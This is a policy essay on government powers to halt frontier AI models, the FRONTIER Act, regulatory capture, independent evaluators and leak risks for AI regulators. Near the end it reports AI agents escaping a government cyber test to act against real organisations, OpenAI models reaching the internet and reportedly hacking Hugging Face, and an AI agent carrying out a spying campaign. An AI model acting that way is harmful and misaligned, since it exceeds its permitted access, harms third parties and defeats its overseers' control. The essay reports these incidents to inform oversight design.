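*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) proposes rising vote thresholds to keep emergencies from becoming normal. The executive may act alone for a week or two. Continuing the emergency for about two months then takes a majority vote in the legislature. The next two-month extension needs 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%, at which point 21 members of a 100-seat chamber could end the emergency. This design lets the executive act immediately, when speed matters most, and makes extensions harder to pass as surprise becomes a weaker excuse. It suits terrorism, where the danger often peaks soon after an attack, better than it suits AI. A model that can help make a pathogen is as dangerous in month eight as in month one unless somebody fixes it, but by then 21 legislators friendly to its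 developer could return it to the market by blocking an extension.

Evidence on how governments use emergency powers is discouraging. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers*, compared natural disasters across countries whose constitutions give the executive more or less extra power in an emergency. Although these powers are meant to save lives, more people died in disasters of similar severity where the executive had more of them. Bjørnskov and Voigt's preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Natural disasters are a good test because constitutions don't cause them. But countries don't receive their constitutions at random, and a country with a weak state or a history of coups may both write strong emergency powers and handle disasters badly.

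*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline while under a state of emergency. If 4 democracies in 100 would otherwise decline in a given year, 7 in 100 would decline under a state of emergency. Some of this increase may have other causes. Wars and economic collapses lead governments to declare emergencies and also damage democracy directly, and a leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency.

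Neither study concerns orders against single companies, and such orders do not suspend elections or civil rights. The studies give good reason to expect that officials will sometimes misuse emergency powers, but they don't reliably indicate how often this would happen with AI models.

### What each safeguard prevents and how long it takes

*Written reasons* commit an official to one account of the danger before anyone challenges it, so the official cannot change the explanation later to fit the evidence. A page of reasons takes a few hours to write, though a full technical report may take weeks.

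*Published criteria* make it harder to single out one company, because a rival's model with the same abilities would face the same test. Officials write them in advance, so they add no delay when a halt is being considered. In late June the Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a strong model approved. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to use and to find. Amazon's discovery would score low on added capability if other models can do the same. Any such list may omit a new kind of danger.

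*Expiry dates* keep an order from continuing just because nobody ends it. They don't delay issuing the order, but officials must spend time renewing it, and it may lapse while the danger remains.

If the government bears the *burden of proof*, it loses when the evidence is weak. This adds no delay if the argument takes place after the order. But if the burden is too high, it blocks justified orders about unlikely disasters.

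*Courts* can order officials to hand over documents and can look for a hidden motive, as Lin did. Getting a judge's approval might take a day if one is on call, and weeks if both sides can present technical evidence. In the Pentagon litigation, which gives a sense of ordinary speed, Lin's first ruling came 23 days after Hegseth's determination, and the two final rulings came after 177 and 206 days. If the June order had been challenged and a preliminary ruling had also taken 23 days, even that ruling would have come after the government lifted the order.

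A *second decision-maker* protects against one official's grudge or panic. Under American electricity law, the Energy Secretary may order emergency measures on the grid only after the President has declared a grid security emergency, as the Department of Energy's *Grid Security Emergency Orders* (2018) describes. The added delay can be as short as a phone call. The protection is weak if the first person can dismiss the second, or if both serve a president who shares the grudge. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary must consult an Under Secretary whom the Secretary appoints.

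*Notice to the legislature* prevents secret orders and doesn't delay a halt if it is given after the order. Legislators can then ask about the order, but notice gives them no power to end it. Their questions may not deter a president whose party controls Congress.

*Compensation* repairs harm instead of preventing it, and it makes an agency consider the costs of its orders because someone has to fund the payments. But full compensation could also deter justified orders. If honest officials stop models that each have a 5% chance of being dangerous, they will stop 19 safe models for each dangerous one on average. Compensation of $2 billion for each safe model would total $38 billion. That is less than the $100 billion disaster prevented by stopping the dangerous one, but agency heads would not want to justify the 19 payments, so the agency would probably never act. Paying only when an order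 was unreasonable on the evidence available at the time avoids most of this problem. The FRONTIER Act does not provide for compensation.

### Putting a price on delay

Whether a safeguard is worth its delay depends on how dangerous the delay is. Let *h* be the chance per day that a disaster happens which the order would have prevented, averaged over all the orders officials propose. Let *d* be the number of days the safeguard adds, and *L* the loss if the disaster happens. For small probabilities, the expected cost of the delay is

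*h* × *d* × *L*.

On the other side, let *q* be the chance that a proposed order is abusive, *s* the share of abusive orders that the safeguard stops, and *A* the harm that an abusive order does. The expected benefit is *q* × *s* × *A*. Requiring approval before an order makes sense when

*hdL* < *qsA*.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a $100 billion disaster, spread evenly over the next 100 days. Then *h* is 0.05%, and each day of delay costs $50 million. Suppose also that one order in ten is abusive, that each abusive order does $2 billion of harm, and that a judge would catch half of them. The judge's review is then worth $100 million per order, which is equal to the cost of a two-day delay. A ten-day review before the order would cost $500 million, five times its benefit.

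If the order instead takes effect at once and the judge rules on day 10, the delay costs nothing. If an abusive order would do $2 billion of harm spread evenly over 45 days, the judge still prevents the last 35 days of harm, or about $1.56 billion. Multiplying by one tenth and one half gives a benefit of $78 million. Reviewing the order afterward therefore gives up $22 million of protection but avoids $500 million of risk. This calculation leaves out the chance that the judge will wrongly rule against halting a dangerous model, but a judge ruling beforehand could make the same mistake.

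This is why nearly every serious proposal puts most of its safeguards after the order. These safeguards can't undo all the harm, however. In the example, each abusive order that the judge catches has already cost the company $444 million. Hospitals and security teams that relied on the model have gone ten days without it, promises the company made under pressure may remain in force, and other companies have seen that critics can be punished. If the effect on other companies raises the harm of an abusive order to $20 billion, review is worth $1 billion and worth waiting up to 20 days for. People who want a judge's approval first may care just as much about safety as those who don't, but expect fear to spread well beyond one company.

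The other important number, *h*, varies enormously. If an attack is under way and the daily chance of disaster is 1%, each hour costs about $42 million, so even three hours spent finding a judge would cost more than the $100 million the review is worth. If eight other models can do what the halted one does, the halt prevents almost nothing, so *h* is close to zero and a weekend's notice costs very little. This supports section 8's rule of notice by default, with an exception for urgent cases. Officials will be tempted to claim urgency in either case. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that Hegseth had chosen the supply chain designation over a milder step because the department had to act quickly. By then Hegseth had been arguing with Anthropic about contract terms for weeks.

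### The June order under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose section 8 of the FRONTIER Act had been in force, Lutnick had issued a provisional order under it on 12 June, and Anthropic had filed every available request the next day.

| Stage | What happened in 2026 | What section 8 would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | Officials reportedly asked for a fix or a pause | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, or written reasons for skipping them |
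| Start | At once, 12 June | At once, 12 June |
| Content | No details of the security concern | The conduct that creates the risk, a preliminary basis, and conditions for lifting the order |
| Congress | Members wrote to Lutnick with questions on 18 June | A copy to four committees by 15 June |
| Request to lift | Talks without a deadline | An answer by 27 June |
| Hearing | None | A decision by 13 July |
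| End | 30 June | 20 July, unless a final order followed |

The halt would have come just as quickly under the Act, so Lutnick's haste is no argument against it. The main difference would have been in the letter, where Lutnick would have had to describe how a jailbroken Fable could contribute to a catastrophe as the Act defines it, and name the fix that would end the halt. If the evidence is as Anthropic describes, such a letter would have been hard to write honestly.

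It might still have been possible. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts only help with a cyber weapon that "is not publicly available", and Anthropic would have pointed out that other models could give the same help. But the bill elsewhere excludes information publicly accessible from "a source other than a foundation model", and officials could have argued from this that a rival chatbot does not count as a public source. Congress should settle this question before an emergency.

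The hearing would have come too late, because the dispute ended 13 days before the deadline for a decision. The 14-day limit on answering a request to lift the order would have helped more, but would have saved only three days. No court would have reviewed the evidence unless a final order had followed. The Act preserves constitutional claims, but the wording covers claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A company that accepts the law but claims that an official used it to punish speech, which is roughly what Anthropic proved in California, might have to wait 45 days to go to court. An amendment allowing retaliation claims immediately would close this gap. It would not have to delay any order, as long as the halt stayed in force while the judge considered the claim.

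Lutnick could also have tried to avoid section 8 by citing foreign military intelligence, as the real letter did, instead of catastrophic risk. The Pentagon's designation would have fallen outside the Act because it concerned reliability in military operations. The request to OpenAI is a closer case, since the Act also covers actions that have the effect of limiting a model's release. But OpenAI would have had to sue, and companies seldom sue just after agreeing to cooperate.

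### Would a statute make things worse?

Some people think the danger of abuse is a reason not to create strong powers over AI at all. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj, who has advised the US government on chip export controls, makes this case against proposals to control the world's supply of AI computing power. Whoever ran such a system would hold enormous power, and in a period of democratic decline they might use it to stay in office for good, which could be as irreversible as the catastrophe the system was meant to prevent. thedavidsj also argues that uranium controls are no precedent, because governments can watch uranium without watching everyone who uses electricity. AI chips, on the other hand, are useful for almost everything, so controlling them closely would mean watching almost everybody.

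The usual reply to concerns about abuse is that halting powers already exist. Lutnick needed no new law to make two models unavailable in an evening, and Transformer called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, with no testing process and no agreed threshold. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) adds that informal arrangements suit both a government that likes to reward allies and punish enemies and large companies with good access to the White House. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. But the existence of improvised powers justifies a new statute only if the statute also removes them.

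The argument about entrenched rulers is strongest against powers that let officials choose who may use the best models. A complete halt takes a model away from everybody, so it is a poor way to gain an advantage. By contrast, the list Lutnick attached to the letter of 26 June let named organizations use Mythos 5, and the government could add or remove names at will. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party's.

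Section 8 would allow such lists, because the flexibility that makes a narrow order less disruptive also lets officials pick out particular users. Congress could keep most of the benefit of that flexibility by allowing exemptions only for published categories, such as power grid operators, and requiring officials to exempt everyone who qualifies. Checking who qualifies would take some days, but the halt would already be in force, so the delay would burden users waiting for exemptions without prolonging the danger.

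## Industry capture and the independence of evaluators

Officials can misuse their power over AI developers, or fail to use it because they depend on those companies. An agency overseeing frontier developers needs information about their models, people who understand them, tools and computing power for testing them, and political allies when legislators debate its budget. The developers can supply all of these. The staff and computing power that Anthropic promised the government during the June halt may well improve its testing, but testers who rely on such help could lose it if they antagonize the company.

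*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that industry capture need not involve corruption. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely in AI because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more than their regulators. Policymakers who realize how little they know ask experts, many of whom work for companies with a stake in the resulting policy.

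### What counts as capture

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of industry capture, argues that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Politicians give companies subsidies, keep out new competitors, restrict substitutes and fix prices in return for votes and money. The public rarely stops them because its losses are spread thinly. Suppose a rule is worth $500 million a year to five developers and costs 250 million adults the same amount in total. Each developer has $100 million a year at stake, while each adult loses $2, too little to justify the time it takes to learn about the rule.

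Stigler's theory suggests that large AI companies would welcome strict rules that small rivals cannot afford. The FRONTIER Act would do little to serve this purpose, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion. But companies can also steer a government towards weak rules, or none. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mostly about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals. Fifteen said companies influence which questions policymakers discuss, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews show what the experts suspect, but they don't measure how much companies changed policy.

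Influence over research is easier to document. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines a 2024 paper that called for AI policy to follow scientific evidence. Five of that paper's seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta and the cofounders of several AI companies, had ties to for-profit companies that the paper did not disclose. A legislator reading the paper would want to know about these ties, even though they don't make its argument wrong.

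Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought scholars were too quick to diagnose capture whenever a rule helped an industry. They proposed a stricter test, in which anyone alleging capture must first say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could refute. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, that the industry intended this, and that it did something that could plausibly have caused the shift. They also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation and may be a reason to abolish the regulator, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefits of regulation and is a reason to repair the regulator.

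California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to prove regulatory capture. Several large developers opposed the bill before Governor Newsom vetoed it, so the industry's intent and actions are easy to show. But proving capture would also require showing that the public needed the bill's shutdown requirement, which is difficult while experts disagree about the risks. Capture is a reasonable suspicion here, but nobody has proved it. Lawmakers therefore have to build protections against capture before they can be sure it is happening.

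### Keeping a distance from politicians

If a minister can dismiss the head of an AI agency, companies can influence the agency by lobbying the minister. The minister can also turn the agency against a critic. A fixed term, a protected budget and a ban on dismissal without good cause would make both harder. But the agency's staff would still meet developers every week, and elected politicians who noticed that the agency had become too friendly with the industry could not easily replace its head.

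A central agency would also attract lobbying from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists schools, health care, finance, law and the media among the fields whose interests AI threatens. Groups in any of these fields might press the agency to hold AI back for reasons unrelated to safety.

A country can reduce this conflict by making the people who test models independent and leaving the decision to halt a model to a politically accountable official. The official could ignore a test result but would have to explain why. The FRONTIER Act partly separates these roles, because outside evaluators assess the largest developers and the Secretary of Commerce decides on emergency orders. However, the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary who licenses the evaluators, so they could still face political pressure.

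Insulation does not remove the conflicts of interest that come with expertise. Most people who can judge a frontier model have worked for a developer or could get a job at one. A former employee may have friends at the company and own shares in it. An evaluator who hopes to be hired may go easy on a future employer, although a developer might also want to hire someone who has proved good at finding flaws.

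Governments often make officials wait before joining a company they have overseen. In a field of five to ten developers, an evaluator who had assessed all of them could not work for any of them during the waiting period, and many good engineers would refuse the job on those terms. Fewer would be deterred by rules that make evaluators sell their shares and bar them from evaluating a former employer for a few years. These rules leave some conflicts of interest in place, but an agency that excluded everyone with ties to the industry would have few people able to understand what the companies showed it.

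### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The FRONTIER Act would give much of the work to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess whether a developer manages its risks adequately. In the July 2026 version, the Under Secretary licenses them and each very large developer retains one. According to Fathom, an organization that campaigns for this approach, the government could revoke the license of an IVO whose work proved inadequate.

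The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives IVOs several strengths. They can ask for unredacted records and for access to staff and systems. A developer may impose security rules, but the IVO must describe any important limit on its access in its report. At least every six months, the IVO must send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see it. The lead assessor must certify that the IVO has no conflicts of interest. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would also report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains.

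Because developers choose their own IVO, an IVO has a reason to be lenient so that it can keep its clients and win new ones. For the separate annual audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the bill forbids making payment depend on the results. That rule alone would not stop a developer from paying a fixed price to an auditor known to be lenient. A developer's power to dismiss an evaluator creates the same incentive. Congress could require a fixed term and let a developer end it early only with the government's consent.

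Trahan released a summary of an updated Act on 19 November 2026 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Under the planned revision, the government would assign IVOs to developers and guarantee their access. How much this helps will depend on who assigns the IVOs, how they do it, and where the money comes from. An experiment on factories in India gives the best evidence on these questions.

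### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. On paper the system had strong safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

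Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half the plants for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
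- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old system and found widespread false reporting. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings did. Auditors put 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

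The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so better firms joining the new system cannot explain the result. Some auditors still cheated. 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) about six months after the last audits. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. A few very dirty plants under the old system also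 influence the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

Because all four changes came as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the pay helped, but no randomized comparison group kept the other changes without it.

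### What would work for AI

Under Gujarat's old system, auditors needed licenses and could lose them, but they still falsified readings for the clients who chose and paid them. An AI regime that relies on these protections should expect similar pressure on its evaluators, even if they are more skilled and more visible.

Random assignment would work for AI, though less well with few evaluators. If three IVOs are qualified and one has a conflict of interest, only two remain in the draw, and both will expect to be assigned the same developer again. Central payment would help more, because an IVO's income would no longer depend on pleasing a client. The FRONTIER Act already has the government charge large developers fees to fund its registry, and Congress could fund evaluations the same way.

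A random draw also protects developers. An official who could pick the evaluator might send a lenient one to an ally and a hostile one to a critic. Drawing at random from all qualified IVOs prevents this and takes no longer than picking one.

Repeat checks are harder to copy in frontier AI because there are so few reports to check. Suppose four developers each receive two reports a year, one report in four is too favorable to the developer, and officials recheck a fifth of the reports. They would catch 8 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.4 bad reports a year, or one every two and a half years. Officials should instead recheck part of every report.

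Checking an evaluator's work also requires a standard to compare it with. A second inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring the concentration of particulate matter again. An independent verification organization (IVO), however, has to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest evaluators could disagree. Paying evaluators for agreeing with each other might only encourage them to give the conventional answer.

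But a report also contains results that others can check, such as how often a jailbreak worked or how well a model did on a biology test. Officials could rerun a sample of these tests. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an overseer secretly changes something and watches whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could similarly ask an IVO to assess a model with a deliberately hidden flaw. If the IVO failed to report it, officials would know to trust its clean reports less, whether the cause was leniency or lack of skill.

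Regulators also need to act on accurate reports. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator had disconnected about a tenth of the plants from their utilities, so plants had good reason to care what auditors wrote. If officials ignore critical IVO reports, developers will have much less reason to fix the problems.

### Public or private evaluators

Private organizations can pay higher salaries than a government agency and can change their methods without waiting for new regulations. Fathom also argues that competition among licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) will improve their methods. Whether it does depends on who chooses the IVO. If developers choose, IVOs may compete by being lenient, but if the government assigns IVOs and measures their accuracy, they have a reason to compete on quality.

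The FRONTIER Act's timetable is slower than one supporter suggests. In a release reproduced by Capitol Releases, the supporter, from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes third-party evaluation as a fast way to build capacity. Under the Act, the Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers need not comply until a year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its license. If that license came on the day the rules were due, developers could wait about 18 months after the Act became law, and if no IVO qualified, they would never have to comply.

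Private evaluation also needs a competent government office to oversee it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions. That office would have to write rules, license IVOs, and read safety frameworks, audits and assessments. Without enough technical staff, it could not tell a careful IVO from a lenient one.

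*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, proposes that the government evaluate models first and gradually hand the work to private evaluators if a healthy market for them develops. ARI also wants the government to keep the authority to act when private evaluators fail. Starting with the government should save time, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models before release. But its agreements with developers are voluntary, so it will depend on their goodwill unless Congress gives it a legal right of access.

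A public evaluator doesn't have to compete for clients, but it may face pressure from a president. After the June order, an IVO that was already familiar with Fable could have given outsiders an independent assessment to compare with the Commerce Department's. If a regime used both kinds of evaluator, a government agency could recheck the IVOs' work, and the IVOs' reports could reveal whether the agency had exaggerated or ignored a danger. However, two groups of outsiders would then need access to the developers' most sensitive systems.

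## Giving regulators information without leaking it

Anyone who examines a frontier model closely learns things that a foreign intelligence service, a rival company or a terrorist would like to know. Developers often cite this as a reason to refuse access, sometimes with good reason. But officials can do much of their work without keeping copies of anything sensitive, which limits what they could leak.

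### What an overseer learns and what a thief gains

A regulator might want six kinds of information from a developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefits and dangers of sharing most of them with outside evaluators.

| Information | What an overseer can judge | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
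| Model weights | Whether the model has dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out | A working copy, free of the developer's monitoring |
| Training methods and data | What dangerous material the model may have learned | A cheaper route to a similar model |
| Test results and transcripts | How dangerous the model is and how carefully the developer looked | Hazardous instructions, and prompts that get past the safeguards |
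| Incident logs | What goes wrong and how fast the developer notices | Weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed |
| Records of internal use | What unreleased models do inside the company, and with which safeguards | Research plans and a list of the systems the models can reach |
| Security plans | Whether the company can protect its weights | A guide to stealing them |

The weights are the most valuable thing to steal, but those of a large model can fill terabytes, and a transfer of that size is fairly easy to notice. A security plan might be 50 pages long. Someone could photograph it in ten minutes, and a hacker could then use it to try to steal the weights.

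Theft by a foreign government is the gravest danger for weights and security plans, because the thief could run the model on its own computers, beyond the reach of any emergency order. Commercial leakage mainly hurts the company, though the public suffers too if developers respond by sharing less with overseers. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works for several developers may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. A third danger is the spread of hazardous knowledge, such as a transcript in which a model corrects someone's plan for making a pathogen, which nobody can withdraw once it gets out.

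A safeguard against one of these dangers may not protect against another. A non-disclosure agreement may deter an evaluator who wants to keep working in the industry, but not a spy. Encryption keeps hackers out of a file but cannot stop an official who has read it from taking a job with a competitor. Access to hazardous instructions should be limited even among trusted people, since most officials can judge how dangerous a model is without reading them.

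Existing state laws mostly avoid the problem by requiring developers to disclose little. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers give officials confidential summaries of risks, but not the test data behind them, and that neither law provides for an independent check. An agency that has only summaries holds little worth stealing, but it cannot tell whether the summaries are misleading. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let officials request code, data and weights.

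### Where the information can escape

Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model gives real help with a pathogen, and sends the full test report to its regulator by email or through an online portal. Several officials save their own copies, and the attachments may stay in their mailboxes for years.

The agency may lack the biologists to check the result, so it hires a contractor to repeat some of the tests. It also depends on outside companies for software and technical support, and attackers can get into its systems through them. Chinese state-sponsored hackers entered the US Treasury's network through a third-party provider (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025, *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*).

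Next, the agency asks a health department about the pathogen and an intelligence agency about who might use it, and members of Congress want a briefing. Each has its own servers, contractors and staff, and the agency that collected the report cannot check how all of them handle it. Some officials will later take jobs in the industry and remember what they read.

A simple formula shows how quickly the risk from insiders grows along this path. Let *n* be the number of people with access, *t* the number of years, and *p* the chance that any one person leaks the information in a given year. If people act independently, the chance that nobody leaks is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *nt* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

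*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ.

An agency that hires very reliable people can still expect a leak if it gives enough of them access. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of a leak over three years is about 6% when 20 people have access and about 78% when 500 do.

Real insiders differ in how likely they are to leak. If 499 of the 500 would never leak and one has a 50% chance of doing so each year, the average annual risk per person is still 0.1%, and the chance of a leak over three years is about 88%. But the agency could then remove the risk by finding that one person, so vetting and monitoring might achieve more than reducing the staff.

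The formula also ignores hackers, who don't need the help of anyone with access. If *r* is the chance of a successful break-in each year, the formula becomes

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ(1 − *r*)ᵗ.

With 20 people and an *r* of 5%, the risk over three years is about 19% instead of 6%. Halving the staff to ten lowers the risk only to 17%, while improving computer security enough to cut *r* to 1% lowers it to 9%, so once few people have access, officials should worry more about network security than about leaks by colleagues.

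AI is probably raising *r*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a 2025 spying campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used an AI coding agent to attack about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In tests published in July 2026, the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, completed an attack on a simulated company network in six or seven out of ten attempts. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. However, the real campaigns so far have exploited familiar faults that an agency can fix, such as unpatched software and default passwords.

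### Break-ins at government agencies

Agencies have often failed to fix them. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) found that hackers had got into its background checks of federal employees and applicants. OPM (2015) reported that the breach affected 21.5 million people and that the hackers stole the fingerprints of about 5.6 million. The files also held health records and financial histories, according to The Daily Signal's *‘Staggering’ Hack of Government Computers Exposes 21.5 Million People, Forcing Director’s Resignation*. The House Oversight Committee blamed a foreign adversary in *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). CyberScoop reported that malware had been on the agency's systems since 2012 and that slow detection led to further intrusions. An AI agency that relied on cleared staff would need similar files on its own inspectors, and a spy could search them for somebody in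 debt.

Hackers entered the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system in 2016. SEC (2019) alleged that they took "test files", which companies could submit in advance to check that the system would accept their real filings. Some of these files contained unpublished earnings. Traders acted on the figures before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The SEC detected the break-in that year but did not discover the trading until August 2017, according to ABA Banking Journal. It eventually charged nine defendants. The SEC had no use for the real earnings, since invented figures would have tested the system just as well. An AI regulator could tell developers not to send confidential information it does not need.

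Encryption may have prevented a serious loss at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In January 2024, intruders broke into a device connected to a tool that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments, much like the documents an AI regulator might collect. CISA (2024) found no sign that they had taken anything. The agency had encrypted the data and kept the keys out of the intruders' reach. But the tool still held submissions going back to 2007, even though the program behind it had expired in July 2023, as CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft* points out. A law that creates a store of sensitive information should also say when officials must delete it.

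A regulator that suffers a breach can also lose access to information. Hackers spied on email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large American banks, and could read roughly 150,000 messages dating from May 2023, according to Fortune (2025). OCC (2025) acknowledged that the messages included highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Banks also regularly send the agency assessments of their own cyber weaknesses. Robertson and colleagues reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically after the breach. Citigroup, which was under an enforcement order, continued to share information electronically, and the OCC's examiners inside the banks kept their access. An AI developer that shares information with the government only under a voluntary agreement could stop more easily than a bank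 can.

In all four cases the intruders broke in over a network, so a smaller staff would not have stopped them. But these cases may understate the risk from insiders, since a quiet leak by an employee is less likely to be discovered than a large hack.

No comparable theft from an AI regulator appears to have become public, but government testers have had trouble containing the models they test. On 28 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AI agents in a cyber test had acted against real people and organisations, and that the institute contained the incident within about an hour. OpenAI has said that its models reached the public internet during several outside evaluations. An agent that can escape a test network could take files with it, so evaluators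 should keep developers' confidential documents on separate computers.

### Developers can lose the same secrets

A document withheld from the government can still leak from the developer. In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Palmer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. Even ordinary customers can learn some secrets. People have used normal access to a model to extract training data and to train imitations, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

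Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of losing its security plan over three years, and an agency's copy carries the 19% risk calculated above. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is about 43%. But officials read security plans to find weaknesses. If their advice led the developer to halve its own risk to 15%, the total would be 31%, close to the 30% risk without oversight. If the same 20 officials read the plan without taking a copy, hackers would have nothing to steal from the agency, and the total would fall to 20%.

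Not keeping copies helps even more when one agency oversees every developer, because a thief who breaks into that agency might get every developer's security plan instead of just one.

### Seeing more while holding less

Officials can inspect information on a company's premises instead of having it sent to them. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where the regulator has inspectors on site with live monitoring data. Frontier AI companies have hosted only short visits. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. On-site inspection creates few copies of sensitive information, but the company largely controls what visitors see.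 A legal right to arrive unannounced and choose the questions would reduce that control without creating more copies.

Officials can test the model itself through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The simplest interface shows only the model's answers. Charnock and colleagues warn that such tests cannot cover the enormous range of possible inputs and have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Deeper access shows the probabilities the model gives to each word or the activity inside its layers, and may let evaluators retrain it, but it also lets them work out some of the model's design. Answer-only access was common by the start of 2026, but outsiders seldom got much more.

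Goyal and colleagues tested how deeply an auditor needs to see into a model. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their depth of access, number of queries, and size. When auditors measured whether a model treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. When they tried to detect lies by language models, they got most of the benefit of access from a single internal layer. A developer that refuses full access could therefore sometimes offer more queries and computing power instead. But when a dishonest developer replaced the model's real response with a different one, deeper access was decisive. This is a problem for regulators, who most need to see inside a model when they don't trust the company. The experiments did not cover catastrophic abilities, and two of the three used only small classifiers, so the tradeoff may differ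 for frontier models.

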